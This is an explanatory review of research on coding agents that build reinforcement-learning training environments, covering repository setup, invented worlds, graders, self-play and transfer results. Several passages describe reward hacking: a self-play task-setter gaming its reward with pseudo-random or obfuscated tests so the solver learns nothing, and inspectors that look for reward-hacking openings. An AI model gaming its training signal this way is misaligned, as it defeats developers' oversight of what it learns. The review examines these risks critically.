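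These numbers are weaker evidence against general agents than they seem. All the agents got the same short request to write a container file that would install the repository, but it didn't tell them to build the container or keep trying until it worked. The general agents finished in under 90 seconds on average and produced 200 to 300 tokens of output, about the length of one short container file. EnvAgent spent between 12 and 43 minutes on each repository. Most of its advantage could therefore have come from building, reading the error and trying again, which a user can also ask Codex or Claude Code to do. EnvAgent also cost more, averaging $10.50 per repository with Claude Opus 4, compared with $0.58 for Claude Code.

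Cheng and colleagues chose cheap models because a strong model can make up for a poor scaffold. That makes sense for measuring what a scaffold contributes, but we can learn little from the results about the best current agents, since all four models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *RAT*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) varied the model instead. They ran their own scaffold on Python repositories and measured the share of unit tests that passed in the finished environment. The score rose from 47.2% with Qwen3-Coder-30B to 63.2% with DeepSeek-V3 and 86.8% with GPT-5.2. The scaffold mattered as well. With DeepSeek-V3, removing the step that searches for a suitable starting container cut the score to 40.5%. The benefit of a better model also depended on the scaffold. Repo2Run, an older scaffold, scored 44.8% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 25.1% with GPT-5.2.

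Huang and colleagues also asked several senior engineers to set up three Python repositories by hand. The engineers got 89.4% of the tests to pass and took 14 minutes on average, while the agent got 91.5% and took 31 minutes. With only three repositories, that is effectively a tie. But a company can run thousands of agents at once far more easily than it can hire thousands of senior engineers to do the same work.

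The published success rates look contradictory until one sees what each of them counts:

| System | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Tests fail without the fix and pass with it | 38.4% of tasks |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | A successful environment build | 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues | The container builds and runs | 81% of repositories |
| Huang and colleagues | A unit test passes in the finished environment | 47% to 87% of tests, depending on the model |

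The first measure is the strictest of those with a clear definition, and the closest to what RL needs. EnvAgent's 81% figure refers only to working containers, which still have no task or grader.

Some repositories won't run for any agent because they need something that isn't in the code. Many of the failures in Huang and colleagues' tests came from programs that tried to contact an outside service without a password or a network connection. Other programs needed system libraries or particular hardware. Neither RAT nor EnvAgent handles software that runs across several containers, as many commercial web services do.

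### Rewriting existing environments to run faster

Agents can also rebuild an environment that already works. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had agents rewrite four games and a physics simulation in faster programming languages. These environments train small neural networks that choose moves, and the simulator often takes up 50% to 90% of the training time. Engineers had previously spent months on such rewrites. Gemini 3 Flash did all five for under $10 each:

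| Environment | Cost | Speed compared with existing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | $0.05 | 42 times faster in training |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | 1.5 times faster in training |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | $3.26 | 37 times the standard version; level with Google's hand-optimised one |
| Pokémon trading card game | $4.98 | 6.6 times faster in training |
| Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator | about $6 | about 22,000 times faster in training |

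Karten and colleagues extrapolated the last cost from five of the program's roughly 30 modules. The large speed-up for Pokémon Showdown comes mostly from a change of hardware. The original, a server for human players, runs battles on an ordinary processor, while the new version runs tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics chip.

A fast copy is useless if it gets the rules slightly wrong, because small errors build up over thousands of moves and the network learns to play a different game. Karten and colleagues therefore tested each copy at four levels:

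1. **Single parts.** Each component has to satisfy known properties. In the running robot, for example, the table of numbers that describes how its mass is distributed must be symmetric.
2. **Combinations.** Parts that work alone must also give the right results together.
3. **Whole games.** The old and new versions start from the same random seed and receive the same moves for 100 games. Every observation and score has to match at each step, or come within a tiny tolerance in the physics simulation.
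4. **Trained players.** A network trained in one version plays in the other, and its average score should stay about the same.

If a test fails at any level, the agent goes back and corrects the code. The lower-level tests help locate the fault, since a mismatch in a whole game shows only that something is wrong. When Karten and colleagues gave the agent only whole-game tests for the running robot, it still hadn't succeeded after 42 rounds. It kept reorganising the code and adding patches for stability, while the real problems were errors such as a force with the wrong sign. With tests at all levels, it finished in five rounds. For Pong, which is much simpler, whole-game tests were enough. In the Pokémon battle simulator, tests of single parts caught 68% of the bugs, tests of combined parts caught 24%, and whole-game tests caught 8%.

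The fourth level covers situations that random moves rarely reach. Pong passed easily, since networks trained in the new version averaged 28.23 there and 28.22 in the original. Karten and colleagues report that all five copies passed, but one result for the running robot exceeded the 100-point difference they allowed. Networks trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version, a gap of 107. The scores varied a lot from run to run, so the gap may be noise, but this result isn't evidence that the two versions are equivalent. Karten and colleagues also point out that stronger players may reach situations where hidden differences show up.

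The speed itself probably matters less for language models. In Karten and colleagues' largest tests, with networks of 200 million weights, the rewritten single-player simulators took up at most 4% of the training time. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion weights, so generating its words and commands probably takes far longer than running a simple game. The more useful result is that a cheap model can copy a complicated program accurately when it can compare its copy with the original at every step. That comparison is harder for someone imitating Amazon's website, because Amazon doesn't share its source code or let outsiders reset the site to a known state.

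### What people still supply

In the pipelines that start from issues, people wrote the software, noticed the problem, fixed it and wrote the tests. Reflection's feature-removal tasks need less of this human work, but they still start from a working program that people wrote and tested. Karten and colleagues' agents wrote every line of the new environments, while the researchers chose the originals and designed the structure of the tests. Even the card game, which had no earlier version suitable for training, started from official rules and a slower reference program in Python. In an early attempt, the agent applied the rules of a different card game, and tests against the right rules exposed the mistake.

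Recorded fixes are plentiful and cheap to turn into tasks. If Gemini 3 Flash kept its success rate in each language across all 213,766 of Guo and colleagues' filtered pairs, it would produce roughly 100,000 tasks for about $64,000 of model usage, or around 60 cents each. Buying that many from vendors, at their usual $200 to $2,000 per task, would cost $20 million to $200 million. This comparison overstates the savings because it leaves out machine time and the further quality checks that Reflection found necessary, and vendors' tasks may be harder.

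But 100,000 tasks is only about a twentieth of the 1.9 million long tasks that Nesov's three months of computing could use. Developers can get more tasks by accepting less popular repositories, buying access to private ones or removing more features from working code. Hard tasks are likely to run short first. Guo and colleagues' filter excludes any change of more than 1,000 lines or ten files, and as models improve, they will solve more of the remaining, smaller tasks on almost every attempt.

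## Can agents create environments from scratch?

For most work, such as rebooking a flight or correcting an invoice, there is no equivalent of a GitHub issue, because nobody publishes the software, the request and a set of tests for the result. To build a training environment for such work, a coding agent has to invent the simulated world, the task and the grader. Agents can now do this for a few dollars or less per environment. Small models trained in these environments score higher on tests that other people wrote, though sometimes only slightly.

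The grader is the hardest part. An agent that invents the whole environment has no developer's fix to check its work against. If it misunderstands something, it may build the same mistake into the world, the instructions and the grader, so comparing the three won't reveal it.

### Grading without a human solution

Researchers have four main ways around this problem. The simplest is to choose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, like the number puzzles in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Planning timetables and delivery routes is often like this too, but replying to an angry customer isn't.

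Another option is to decide the answer first and hide it. For example, a program could scatter 37 failed logins through a log file to create a counting task whose answer is already known. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A language model writes each task together with a hidden record of the exact files, paths and results that a correct attempt should produce. It then builds a container, with up to three rounds of repair, and uses the hidden record to write the final tests. Those tests must fail when run before anyone has attempted the task.

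The hidden record can still be wrong, or the instructions can be too vague. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3 attempt every task 16 times and kept only the tasks it solved at least once. This removed about half and left 3,255. The filter also removes valid tasks that are too hard for o3, which limits how difficult the collection can be. A company training its strongest model can't avoid this limit by filtering with a stronger one, because it doesn't have one.

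For imitations of business software, the grader can compare the database before and after an attempt. If the task is to cancel one order, that order's status should change and the other orders should stay the same, whichever steps the model took. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments this way. GPT-5 expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, a database to support them, sample records, tools for reading and changing those records, and grading code. When code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average environment had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and cost less than a dollar in model usage.

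The database comparison wasn't reliable enough alone, because a bug in the invented application can leave the wrong records after a correct attempt. So Wang and colleagues gave a judging model the comparison and a log of the trained model's actions, and let the judge make the final decision. They tested three kinds of grader by training with each. On a benchmark of function calling (choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs), an 8-billion-weight model scored 55.5 after training with the judge alone, 60.0 with code alone and 65.9 with both.

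A quicker method is to write no application and have a language model generate each tool's response. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 6,800 environments of this kind. But the generated responses can be inconsistent, for example by showing an order as active after it was cancelled. Wang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-5 generating the responses, using the same tasks and tools as in the coded environments. Training in the coded environments gave better results for all three model sizes on all three benchmarks.

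The remaining approach is to take a working program and damage it. Reflection does this with real repositories. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) had agents invent the programs too. Their pipeline, SWE-Playground, proposes a project, such as a compiler, and divides it into tasks about the size of one code change. One agent writes strict tests for a task, and another writes code that has to pass them. A mistake in either the tests or the code will probably make the tests fail, so a pass is evidence that both are correct. It's weaker evidence than a human developer's fix, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the tests and the code and could have misread the task in the same way twice.

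Once the program works, an agent can create a task by planting a bug in it, and a test that now fails confirms that the bug has an effect. The agent can also plant a bug that the existing tests miss and ask for a new test that exposes it, or remove the code inside every function and ask for the whole program to be rebuilt. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for terminal work, describes a similar method. To create more tasks, its pipeline takes environments that have already passed their checks and plants faults in them, rewrites them or makes them harder.

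### From a theme to a working game

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, counted how many invented environments fail at each stage. They started with 100 themes for small games, such as escaping from a dream by finding the right sequence of rooms, and had Claude 4 Sonnet build them:

1. **Design.** The model expands the theme into goals, rules and a scoring system, then writes these into a structured configuration file.
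2. **Code.** Coding agents write the game, a program that generates levels, and a validator that checks each level and estimates its highest possible score. They have up to 40 steps to fix errors.
3. **Execution test.** A simple agent plays for a short while to see whether the game crashes or hangs. Of the 100 games, 90 passed.
4. **Level test.** The level generator makes up to 15 levels, and the validator checks, for example, that the player can reach the goal. This left 87 games.
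5. **Reliability test.** GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both play. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the scoring is probably close to random, and the pipeline discards the game. This left 65.

The reported success rate of 65% is therefore correct, but to count as a success, a game only had to run, produce valid levels and not consistently reward the weaker player. A game whose rules differ slightly from its instructions could pass all three tests. The validator's estimate of the highest possible score was also sometimes too low, and some players scored above it.

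The reported cost of $4.12 per environment seems to be an average over all 100 themes, including the failures. If so, each game that passed cost about $6.30.

Most of the losses came at the reliability test, and clearer themes reduced them. For 25 of the themes, a person pointed out gaps and contradictions, and the model rewrote the theme before any coding began. The original dream theme had rooms with "weird physics". In the revised version, the red and blue doors swap destinations in anti-gravity rooms, and the player has 40 steps. Of these 25 themes, 80% became usable games, compared with 60% of the other 75. Some of that gap could be chance, but it makes sense that an agent does better when told exactly what to build.

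Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the games as a benchmark, on which o3 did best with 49% of the possible score and GPT-4o-mini got 12%. The games are small programs, with an average of 471 lines of code and six possible actions. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate stronger models on six of the games. Its average score rose from 17.5% to 25.1%, but this was measured on the same six games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training helped with anything else.

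### Office tasks at eight cents each

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated environments for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which connect a language model to someone's email, calendar and files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 1,040 of them for $80. They were so cheap partly because Claude didn't have to build the 15 imitation email, calendar and customer-record services, which came from Claw-Eval, a benchmark that people had made. Claude wrote the requests, the sample data and the scoring rules.

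Some of those rules are weak. One task asks the assistant to restore a corrupted database from its WAL journal, a log of recent changes. The only file supplied is a text file with the database's details and a recovery procedure. The assistant earns 35% of the task's completion score if its answer mentions "WAL", "journal" and "recovery", all of which appear in the request. Another 10% depends on two more keywords, and half the score depends on a judging model's rating. The remaining 5% is for creating a recovered database file, but the rule checks only that the file exists.

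Li and colleagues report that their tasks match or exceed human-made ones in quality. A judging model gave them 0.59 out of 1 for coherence, compared with 0.51 for Claw-Eval, and 3.54 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.38. But the judge couldn't see the code of Claw-Eval's graders, and the researchers attribute the coherence gap to this. Neither rating measures whether a high score means that the assistant did the job. Li and colleagues used the environments to evaluate existing models and didn't train one, so they report no gains on outside tests. They suggest that the same system could produce training environments aimed at a model's current weaknesses.

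### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Three of these projects trained models and then tested them on benchmarks from outside the generated set:

| Project | Environments built by | Model trained | Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | A language model, with o3 as the filter | Qwen3-8B, already tuned on terminal work | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% | 6.7% |
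| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B | BFCLv3, function calling | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| | | | τ²-bench, customer service | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | | | MCP-Universe, real online tools | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| | | | SWT-Bench Lite, tests that expose bugs | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| | | | Commit-0 Lite, rebuilding libraries | 6.6% | 10.4% |

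All of the scores in the table rose, but the terminal result shows that a model can improve a lot on generated tasks and barely improve on tasks people wrote. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same generator. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks written by people, it went from 2.2% to 3.4%, or about one more task solved.

The environments from GPT-5 transferred better. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with RL in 526 of them, and all of the models improved on all three benchmarks. But most of the benefit was on easy problems. On function calling, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the easiest group of tasks and 1.1 points on the hardest.

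These gains came despite many bugs in the environments. Two judging models examined 100 environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, but estimated that the bugs blocked only 12% to 14% of the tasks. This is some evidence on Greenblatt's question about how much damage flawed environments do. Small models, at least, can learn even when most environments have bugs, as long as most of the tasks still work.

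The large improvement on bug fixes needs the same caution as Guo and colleagues' result, because Zhu and colleagues didn't use RL either. They trained their models to imitate 704 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.

In the projects by Wang and Zhu, the builder was also far more capable than the model it helped to train. The feedback loop, however, needs environments that can challenge the builder's successor. GPT-5's environments might do that to some extent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 63% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 36%. Of the tasks that needed 11 or more tool calls, 69% were solved by neither model, though some of those may be broken.

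DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its leading model partly on invented environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that built 1,827 of them. The agent constructs an environment, writes tools for it as functions, and then creates a task with a solution and a function that checks answers. It then makes the task harder in steps, updating the solution and the checker each time. Starting with an easy task gives the agent a working version before it tries a harder one that might fail. DeepSeek also trained the model on tens of thousands of repository environments and on search tasks, so its benchmark scores don't measure the separate effect of the invented environments.

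By September 2026, DeepSeek had divided the work of building coding environments among several agents. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent builds an environment, tests it and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several others attempt the task. A separate inspector reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, scoring rules that don't match the instructions, and opportunities for reward hacking.

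NVIDIA demonstrated a much simpler case in July 2026, in which one agent did everything from writing the environment to training a model on it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote a program that draws coloured stars on canvases of various sizes for a model to count by colour. Codex then trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that can read images, and its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

That score is for counting stars in the generated pictures, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at reading charts or counting other objects. The task was also favourable, because a program that draws the stars can keep the exact answer. A person chose the task, pointed Codex to an existing environment as a pattern, and asked for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers instead of rewards. NVIDIA makes the training software and sells the hardware it ran on, so the company had good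 reason to pick an example that would go well. The demonstration is still useful evidence that a coding agent can connect all the pieces on a single GPU.

### How varied and realistic are they?

Varied environments matter a great deal for training. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on ten environments, it became much worse on outside tests. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved again. Their collection is varied by the usual measures, since it covers shopping, finance, travel and social media, and a search for duplicated functions across environments found none.

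But the environments all have the same basic form, so even a large number of them leaves out some situations. In each one, a user has already logged in, the information is in a database, and the model completes the request by calling tools. None involve web browsing or requests the model should refuse. After this training, the 8-billion-weight model's score on the hallucination part of the function-calling benchmark fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the training always rewarded it for using a tool.

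The worlds also contain unusually little irrelevant material. GPT-5 created only the database tables and tools that the ten tasks needed. The average database held 129 records, and half of the tasks took Claude Sonnet 4.5 six steps or fewer. In a real company, most files and records are irrelevant to a given task, and finding the right ones is a large part of the work. Halluminate's contract task is much closer to that. GPT-5's imitation of a shop is far cheaper than the website copies that vendors sell, but it is a very different product.

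Li and colleagues see a similar gap in their own environments. Their imitation services return random errors on a quarter of calls but otherwise behave predictably. Real services have logins that expire, formats that change between versions, and mailboxes with years of history. A model could learn to rely on that predictability and then fail with real services.

The most direct comparison with real software comes from Zhu and colleagues, who set their invented projects against three collections made from GitHub repositories:

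| Training data for the 32-billion-weight model | Attempts | Bug fixes | Tests that expose bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| SWE-Gym, real repositories | 491 | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| R2E-Gym, real repositories | 3,300 | 34.4% | 3.3% |
| SWE-smith, real repositories | 5,000 | 40.2% | 13.8% |
| SWE-Playground, invented projects | 704 | 31.2% | 18.1% |

Models trained on the two largest repository collections did better at fixing bugs, while those trained on SWE-Playground's invented projects did better at writing tests. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that their environments produce more versatile coding agents. I think the difference comes mainly from the choice of tasks, since SWE-Playground included practice at writing tests and the repository collections concentrated on fixing bugs. When Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model only on bug fixes from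 the invented projects, its score for writing tests didn't improve, which supports this explanation.

One advantage of invented projects is that developers can ask for whatever kind of practice is missing. Models also seem to learn a lot from each attempt, although these attempts were nearly three times as long as R2E-Gym's. Real repositories are still the better source of problems nobody would think to invent, such as a conflict between two old libraries or a bug report that leaves out the important detail.

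Several developers now combine the two, with agents writing the code around problems from real work. *SETA* (2026) describes more than 4,500 terminal environments that were first converted from existing material, then varied and made harder by a second pipeline. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model whose environments were based on real situations in the semiconductor industry that experts had reviewed. DeepSeek collects its employees' reports of cases where its models failed them and turns these into new environments.

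## Has training on agent-built environments made models better at building them?

Training on agent-built environments has made models better at building them only in small experiments so far. Models get much better at building environments when developers train them directly on that task, and one small model got better at designing its own training as the training went on. But nobody seems to have shown a coding agent learning from environments it built, building better ones as a result, and then improving again by training on those.

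The experiments in which GPT-5 or Claude built environments for much weaker models don't answer this question. Neither does the experiment with Shi and colleagues' puzzle-writing model, because solving more puzzles doesn't guarantee that the model will write better ones.

### Does building environments help with coding, and the reverse?

In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) at StepFun trained a model specifically to get repositories running in containers. They recorded agents doing this work, kept the successful runs, removed the long and repetitive ones, and trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to imitate the rest. On Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark for the same job, the share of tasks whose tests failed without the developer's fix and passed with it rose from 19.5% to 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.5% with the same scaffold. The original model often added the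 new tests and then restored the old files, which silently deleted the tests. Errors of that type fell by 79% after training.

To test whether learning to build environments also improves ordinary coding, the team trained several versions of the model on a fixed amount of coding data plus varying amounts of environment-building data. With equal amounts of each, the model scored 2.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than with coding data alone, and 2.1 points higher on a multilingual version of the benchmark. The largest gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 3.4 points, which came with half as much environment-building data as coding data.

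Some of the gain may have come from having more examples of any kind, because these comparisons don't control for the amount of training. The model trained on equal amounts of each kind of data saw twice as many tokens as the baseline, and no version received the same quantity of extra coding data instead. Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, since doubling the environment-building data a second time made bug fixing slightly worse.

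The loop depends more on the opposite effect, that practice at coding makes a model better at building environments. This effect was smaller: adding coding data to environment-building data raised the Multi-Docker-Eval score from 34.4% to 35.6%, again with no control for the extra training. In a separate test that held the amount of training constant, choosing better environment-building examples added 2.7 points. The coding data came from an existing dataset, not from attempts inside containers the model had built, so the experiment tested the two effects separately rather than the full loop.

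*Step 3.5 Flash* also reports benefits in both directions, for a much larger model with 196 billion weights. StepFun trains specialist models in different fields and then combines their skills in one general model, so it could treat environment building as another speciality. DockSmith and the later system both succeed about 40% of the time, but on different repositories, so we can't tell from these rates whether StepFun's builders are improving.

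### A model that redesigns its own training

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the missing link between training on agent-built environments and getting better at building them, though in a very simple setting. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had to plan routes for several pieces across a grid with holes so that every piece reached its goal without colliding with another. A program generated the grids. Between training rounds, the model read a breakdown of its failures, such as collisions and falls into holes, for each grid size. It then chose three numbers for each of eight sizes: that size's share of the next 4,000 grids, the density of holes, and the share of grids on which one piece has to wait for another.

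Training lasted three rounds and used only two pieces. The tests used three, four or five, and counted the share of plans that broke no rules:

| Who chose the training settings | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Nobody (one random set) | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The original, untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model being trained | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

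The last two rows differ only in which version of the model designed the practice. Training on the grids had made the model better at choosing which grids to practise on. In its first redesign, the untrained model put all the practice into grids of 6×6 or smaller. The trained model kept all eight sizes, giving the most practice to 8×8 and 9×9 grids and only 5% to 10×10 grids, which were still too hard to teach it much.

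That is good evidence that learning a task can improve the design of training for that task. But the model did far less than build an environment, because people wrote the generator, the grader and the design guidelines, and the model could change only 24 numbers. The result was also fragile. When Chen and colleagues added a full description of the RL algorithm and its settings to the design prompt, the three-piece score fell to 38.8%, below the score from random settings. Changing the prompt this way affected the score about twice as much as changing which version of the model did the designing. The researchers also chose their final prompt from six candidates by comparing results on the test grids, which probably inflates the headline figure.

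The paper describes its 4-billion-weight model as a better environment designer than GPT and Gemini. But its tables compare the models at solving the grids, which doesn't show which model would design better training.

### Setting bugs for itself to fix

In most of the other experiments, one model both sets problems and solves them. In *Absolute Zero*, an early example, the model writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The scoring is reliable, but a model that learns only from a Python interpreter will learn Python but little about how large projects work.

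Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, made that objection and moved the exercise into real repositories. They used a 32-billion-weight coding model from Meta and gave it containers in which the code already ran, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. The model worked out how to run the tests, broke the code in several places, and deleted or weakened the tests that would have revealed the damage. Checks then confirmed, among other things, that the original code passed, the broken code failed, and every changed file contributed to the failure.

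The same model next tries to repair the code. It gets the tests it removed earlier instead of a bug report. If a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new, more natural-looking bug.

The bug-setter's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The setter scores 0.775 for a bug repaired in one of eight attempts, 0.1 for a bug repaired in four, and −0.575 for a bug repaired in seven. It therefore does best with bugs that are very hard but not impossible to repair.

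After 150 steps of self-play training, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the model on human-written bug reports and tests instead, with the same containers, settings and number of steps. The self-play model scored higher throughout training. This is the fairest comparison with human-made tasks in any of these experiments, although it doesn't control for cost, and both runs used containers that somebody else had already built.

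There are hints that the model got better at setting bugs. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs worked less well than letting the model keep setting new ones, though new bugs might help simply because they're new. Rewarding the model only for setting valid bugs worked almost as well as also rewarding it for their difficulty, so it probably hadn't learned much about aiming bugs at its own weaknesses. The human-written instructions had a clearer effect. When asked simply to introduce bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements produced bugs that were much better for training.

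Wei and colleagues also tried training the model only to insert bugs, and it got worse at fixing them. That seems to contradict DockSmith, where practice at building environments helped with coding. The results may differ because DockSmith's model imitated successful work and kept training on ordinary coding.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes a more deliberate way to choose bugs. The system draws lessons from the model's past attempts, and the model uses them to propose repair tasks that target its weaknesses. This is similar to how Chen and colleagues' model used its list of failures, but with real code.

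### Why a task-setter can get worse with practice

A task-setter can earn its reward with pointless tasks, because the reward depends on how often the solver succeeds and not on whether the solver learns anything. Chess and Go don't have this problem, because a player can't win by making the game pointless.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the setter gets the highest available reward and the solver learns nothing. Under their reward, the setter does best when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, so a setter that controls the tests could write one that passes at random with that probability. If the rules forbid randomness, the test can pass or fail based on a number computed from the solution's text, which looks random but always gives the same result for the same solution. If the rules fix the tests, the setter can hide the random behaviour in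 the program itself and scramble the code until nobody can find it.

A setter with a less devious strategy can get stuck on one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the setter can add a digit whenever the solver improves, which keeps the success rate at 20% forever without teaching anything else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the setter close to real code and its original instructions, and stopping its training before it discovers its best strategy. This limits how much the setter can improve, even though it is half of a self-improvement loop.

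*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, separates three requirements for a training task. The task has to be valid, the model has to be able to learn from it, and it has to exercise abilities the model will need later. Running code can check validity, and pass rates give a rough idea of what a model can learn, but neither shows whether the model will need the abilities it is practicing.

Two recent projects try to keep new tasks useful by comparing them with tasks from outside the loop. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a bug-setting model that earns extra reward when its bugs resemble a small set of reference bugs, some of them written by people. The solver also practises on the reference bugs. Together, these changes raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play, to roughly 36%. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models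 but only 3.4 on bugs written by people, the kind that matters most to a working programmer.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs, in which a model proves theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. They found that existing self-play methods stop improving because the setter learns to write artificially complicated problems. To fix this, they had the model also act as a guide, scoring each new problem on how natural it is and how closely it relates to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. In fewer than 80 rounds, this method passed the level where they expected their strongest ordinary RL run to flatten out. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than one with 671 billion weights given four attempts at each.

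This experiment ran longer than any of the others, and its results are encouraging for self-play. But it relied on a proof checker as dependable as the rules of Go and on target problems that guided the setter, and someone building a simulated accounting department has neither.

### Writing whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the proposed loop by training a model to write complete environments. The same model alternates between designing small Python games and playing them. Each game has its own rules and grader. In a separate experiment, the model designs office-style software with tools and a database. Each round, it reads new documents for ideas, such as physics textbooks or computer code.

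For each game, the designer also writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer. The model then plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. If its average score is 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, the gap is 0.35. A large gap suggests that the game is possible and that the model still has something to learn from it. There is no gap if the game is broken, because the hint doesn't help, or if the model has already mastered the game. The gap makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The rest depends on how close the success rate is to the 40% to 60% range.

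With a 30-billion-weight model, 400 training iterations on these games raised the average score on eight outside tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning:

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE, 400 environments engineered by people | 53.0 |
| New environments written throughout training | 58.3 |

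The comparison with RLVE is more impressive than most, because RLVE also adjusts its difficulty as the model improves. Liu and colleagues' method had the same number of iterations as RLVE, but it also uses compute to design games and play them with hints, so its advantage would be smaller with equal compute. With the two smaller models, it beat RLVE by less than two points but did worse on competition mathematics.

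The designer itself also appears to have improved. Its instructions stayed the same throughout the run, yet the share of physics games that printed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The share of games that the player won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third, even though the player was getting better. The rest were still too easy, too hard or broken.

Two of the control runs differ only in whether the designer was trained. Both used documents, and neither kept a memory of earlier games. The average score was 53.2 with training for the designer and 40.5 without it, which is far below where the model started. This 12.7-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit of training the designer, since the fixed set of games from the same untrained designer did not cause a similar drop. Something else seems to have gone wrong in the weaker run.

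Outside documents also mattered a great deal. Without them, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, and scores peaked early and then declined. Liu and colleagues also think a designer can't write environments more complex than its underlying model can express. If so, the loop could make better use of a model's existing abilities for some time, but would eventually need a larger model.

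In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds simulated places, a separate agent learns to act in them, and the coding agent changes its approach according to how the learner did. This can produce a series of environments well suited to the learner. But the coding agent gets only feedback and none of the learner's new skills, so this arrangement doesn't let gains compound.

### Do the gains shrink from round to round?

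The clearest round-by-round scores come from *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Starting from 101 real issues, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder learned to plant bugs and repair them. *SWE-growth* first tested how much a model could learn from such bugs alone. The model tried 63 tasks four times each, failing every attempt on 47 and passing every attempt on three. GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task, so it could learn nothing from these 50 tasks, or 79% of the total.

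They therefore added a stronger model as a teacher, which solved 17 of the 47 hopeless tasks at least once. When the teacher solved a task in at least two of four attempts, the student imitated its solutions. The student then trained with RL on tasks that it solved only some of the time and the teacher solved more often. The bug-setter earned a reward for producing either kind of task.

| | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
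|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Pro** | | | | |
| Self-play alone | 27.7% | 28.2% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| With the teacher | 27.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
| Self-play alone | 11.0% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| With the teacher | 11.0% | 13.8% | 16.0% | 17.2% |

Only the last two rounds are comparable, because round 0 includes examples from another strong model, Kimi K3. With the teacher, the gain fell from 1.7 points to 1.5 on SWE-bench Pro and from 2.2 to 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. Scores vary by one or two points between repeated evaluations, so these drops could be noise. The standard error on each SWE-bench Pro gain is about 0.9 points, too large to tell whether those gains are shrinking, steady or growing.

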